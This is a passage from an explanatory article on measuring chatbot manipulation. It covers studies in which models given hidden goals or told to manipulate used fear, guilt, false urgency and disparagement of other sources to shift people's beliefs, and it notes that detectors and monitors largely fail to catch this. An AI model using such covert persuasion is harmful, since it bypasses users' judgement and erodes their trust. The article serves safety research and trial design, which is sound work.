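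*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with the model Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, personal finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictitious funds, one safe and one risky, or chose between two fictitious food supplements.

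The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first turned over information cards that favoured one side. The second chatted for at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal of promoting that side and instructions not to deceive or invent facts. The third chatted with a model that had the same goal but was instructed to use manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, people gave their views again and could act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus. The table shows the share of each group who did so. A view counts as "stronger" if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least halfway to the extreme, and as "reversed" if someone who had leaned the other way changed sides.

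| | Cards | Chat with a hidden goal | Chat told to manipulate | Clear difference from the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** stronger view | 47% | 55% | 56% | Both chats higher |
| Reversed view | 31% | 46% | 49% | Both chats higher |
| Willing to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | Both chats higher |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | None |
| **Finance:** stronger view | 17% | 42% | 49% | Both chats higher |
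| Reversed view | 35% | 62% | 65% | Both chats higher |
| Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | None |
| Invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | Both chats higher |
| **Health:** stronger view | 58% | 50% | 59% | Hidden-goal chat lower |
| Reversed view | 46% | 41% | 55% | Manipulative chat higher |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | None |
| Paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% | None |

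Conversation outperformed the cards on three of the four measures in both policy and finance. In health, the results for beliefs were mixed, and neither chat changed what people did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to its instructions, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on those topics.

The cards may explain as much of this pattern as the chatbot does. The manipulative chat strengthened the views of 49% to 59% of people in each of the three areas, whereas the cards did so for 17% in finance and 58% in health. The health cards contained apparent user reviews, which may be more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. A chatbot can therefore seem more powerful when it is compared with less persuasive static material.

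The study had no group that received neither cards nor a persuasive chat, so it can't be used to calculate the ratio of the chat's effect to the cards' effect. It measured beliefs and small decisions immediately after a single session, but not distress. People in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests its chatbot only on Americans may learn little about its effects in India.

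### Manipulative wording and its effects

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model tried to manipulate people. In the policy conversations, an AI judge looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 8.8% of replies from the model that had only a hidden goal, and in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate. Yet the effects on people were almost the same in both groups, as the first four rows of the table show.

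Instructions to manipulate had some additional effect on beliefs about finance and health. But the researchers did not count cues in those areas because they had validated their judge only on policy.

People were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting it.

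Another experiment supports this. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, in most cases while it pursued a hidden aim. The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations, which gave nine scores. Only one score correlated with how much people's beliefs changed, and only weakly (ρ = 0.137). AI models that read the conversation and predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But the best model's typical error was still about 20 points out of 100, nearly as large as the standard deviation of the changes themselves (about 22).

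A company that reduces manipulative wording can't assume that its chatbot has become less influential, because the persuasion experiments described earlier traced much of a chatbot's influence to facts, which a detector for guilt and false urgency would miss. Akbulut and colleagues still consider manipulative wording worth measuring, because trying to bypass someone's judgement is wrong even when it fails. Some replies, such as instructions for self-harm, can be judged unacceptable without measuring their effect.

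Simulated users can also distort these counts. When an AI model played the participant, the rate of manipulative replies rose from 8.8% to 22.3% if the tested model had a hidden goal, and from 30.3% to 64.5% if it was told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people talk, though they could also prompt the tested model more aggressively when no real person would read its replies.

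### An experiment with five groups

A better experiment would separate the features that a chat and an information card differ in. Everyone would begin by writing a few sentences about a mild worry of their own, such as poor sleep. This gives the groups some of the same activity and supplies the details needed for tailoring. The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of five groups:

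1. a conversation with the chatbot about something unrelated
2. a generic text about the worry
3. a text tailored to what the person wrote
4. a transcript of someone else's conversation about a similar worry
5. a live conversation about their own worry.

The same model should write all the material, and every participant should know that an AI wrote it. Both texts should be about as long as a typical conversation in a pilot study and contain about as many claims. Each reader in the fourth group is a yoked control, who reads the transcript of one person's conversation in the fifth group. Some people in the fifth group will quit early, and the study has to include their transcripts, or the readers will see only the conversations that went well.

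| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Generic text minus unrelated conversation | The effect of the content as a static medium |
| Tailored text minus generic text | The effect of fitting the content to the person |
| Live conversation minus tailored text | What contingent replies and taking part add to tailoring |
| Transcript minus generic text | The effect of what comes up in a dialogue, without any influence over it |
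| Live conversation minus transcript | The effect of being the person the chatbot is answering |

If the live conversation and the tailored text have the same effect, developers can learn most of what they need from fixed texts. If the conversation has a larger effect than both the tailored text and the transcript, the interaction itself contributes to the effect. If the transcript has as large an effect as the conversation, the cause is probably something that dialogue brings out, such as answers to common objections.

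Before starting, researchers should choose one main outcome, such as worry on a 100-point scale. They should also measure participants' certainty and sleep, whether they avoid friends or activities, and how often they go back to ask for reassurance. An average can hide people moving towards opposite extremes, as in the simulations of sycophancy, so researchers should also report the spread of scores and how many people got much worse.

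Participants should answer the main questions right after the session, the next day and a month later. The next-day survey shows whether relief or worry outlasts the session, and the one-month survey shows whether any effect remains. Measuring dependence and isolation requires a separate, longer trial of the kind described for companion chatbots.

### How many people it needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference worth detecting (δ) and the standard deviation of the scores (σ). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the formula is

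n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Persuasion experiments have found that a conversation moves people about 3 points further than a text. To detect a difference of that size (δ = 3) with a standard deviation of 25 (σ = 25), a study needs about 1,090 people per group, or 5,450 across five groups. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many people.

Asking people about their worry before the experiment as well as afterwards reduces the number of participants needed, because the analysis can then account for how worried they were at the start. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². For example, 556 people per group would be enough if the correlation were 0.7. Testing four comparisons without raising the overall risk of a false positive would require about 790 per group, even with the earlier rating. Researchers should also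 recruit extra people to allow for dropouts.

Many experiments in this field are much smaller because they look for larger effects. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, calculated that they needed 130 people per group to detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. A difference of 3 points is 0.12 standard deviations, which a study of that size would have about a 16% chance of detecting.

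A large company could afford such a study. Smith and colleagues paid participants $14 an hour for a half-hour study. At that rate, a single session with 5,450 people would cost about $38,000, before recruitment fees, follow-up surveys and staff.

Even this experiment would be too small to detect rare harms. If none of the 1,090 people in the live group had a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 360.

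### Protecting the people who take part

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot causes severe harm by trying to cause it. Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and small sums of money, then explained the deception with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm and, at the end, told participants about the hidden aim. They did not contact participants later, so we don't know whether the explanation reversed the changes in belief.

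Psychological harm is hardest to test for in the people most at risk. A study that excludes anyone with a history of psychosis or suicidal thoughts can't show that a system is safe for them, but a study that includes them should never give them a chatbot that the researchers have deliberately made worse. One solution is to recruit people who already use a chatbot and randomly give half of them a version with additional safeguards. This shows whether the safeguards help without exposing anyone to more risk than they had already chosen. Researchers can use simulated users to test versions that are too dangerous for people.

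A study also needs stopping rules written before it begins. The software should end a session if a participant mentions suicide or if their distress rises by a set amount, and a trained person should then contact them. The analysis must include these participants and count them as having bad outcomes, because leaving them out would remove the clearest evidence of harm.

An independent committee should also be able to stop the whole study, or one group within it. If the committee checks the results five times at even intervals and stops as soon as one crosses the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%, so each check needs a stricter threshold. The committee may reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, because stopping a safe study early does much less damage than continuing a dangerous one.

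### Monitoring after release

Testing before release will always miss something. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users based on real conversations to test chatbots that give medical advice in Kenya, South Africa and India. It still recommends monitoring the chatbots after release, because real conversations were longer and more varied than the simulated ones.

Monitoring is more informative if a company releases a new version to a random sample of users first. Any lasting difference in signs of crisis between them and everyone else would then be due to the new version rather than the season or the news. OpenAI reports signs of suicidal planning in 0.15% of weekly users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.20%, a company would need about 110,000 users on each version. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users but far more than most outside researchers could recruit, so they depend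 on companies to run the comparison and publish it.

Some harms are hard to recognise from text. Smith and colleagues built a chat window that labelled manipulative tactics as they occurred. In an experiment with 488 people, those who saw the labels moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim. But the labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which an outside monitor could not read. When two people tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. A company that monitors its logs for manipulation would face the same difficulty.

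### What the law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, to distort people's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban covers these practices only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Article 5 does not specify how a company should test for such harm.

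That threshold is hard to study because an ethical experiment has to stay well below it. A regulator would have to argue from small effects in experiments, risky replies in simulations and individual cases that significant harm was likely. A company could reply that none of this evidence demonstrates that likelihood. Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure milder outcomes, partly because small harms to many people can add up to a large harm to society.

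Some US states have more specific rules for AI companions. California's Senate Bill 243, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite as an early safeguard, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer at-risk users to crisis services. Operators must also make clear that the companion is an AI if users could mistake it for a person and, by default, remind known minors every three hours to take a break. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human.

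These two state laws mostly concern particular replies and reminders, which a company can check one at a time. Neither requires a trial to test whether months of use leave people more isolated or more convinced of something false.

### Why cheap tests are still worth running

Single-turn tests are fast enough to run on every new version of a model. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which scores replies to the opening messages of conversations, covered 22 models in May 2026 and later added four released in September. A single-turn test, which costs almost nothing to run, might have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update before its release. If a model encourages self-harm in its first reply, there is no reason to test it on thousands of volunteers.

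Fixed prompts also make comparisons fairer in one respect, because every chatbot answers the same messages. A simulated user adapts to each chatbot, so two chatbots get different messages, and a difference in their scores may come partly from that. However, developers can train a model to do well on fixed prompts they have seen, so some should stay secret.

Judging replies one at a time may lose less information than the sleepless woman's conversation suggests. In SIM-VAIL, the average score of the individual replies correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation. But those replies came from conversations of several exchanges, and a test that sends only an opening message would not have produced most of them.

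A test can get around this by starting in the middle of a conversation, as *DelusionEval* does, and it costs little more to run than an ordinary single-turn test. *EUDAIMONIA* includes 229 real conversations in which the opening exchange was harmless and the first violation came later. For the sleepless woman, the test could give the chatbot the first four exchanges and her last message, then check whether the reply acknowledges that she has stopped seeing her friends.
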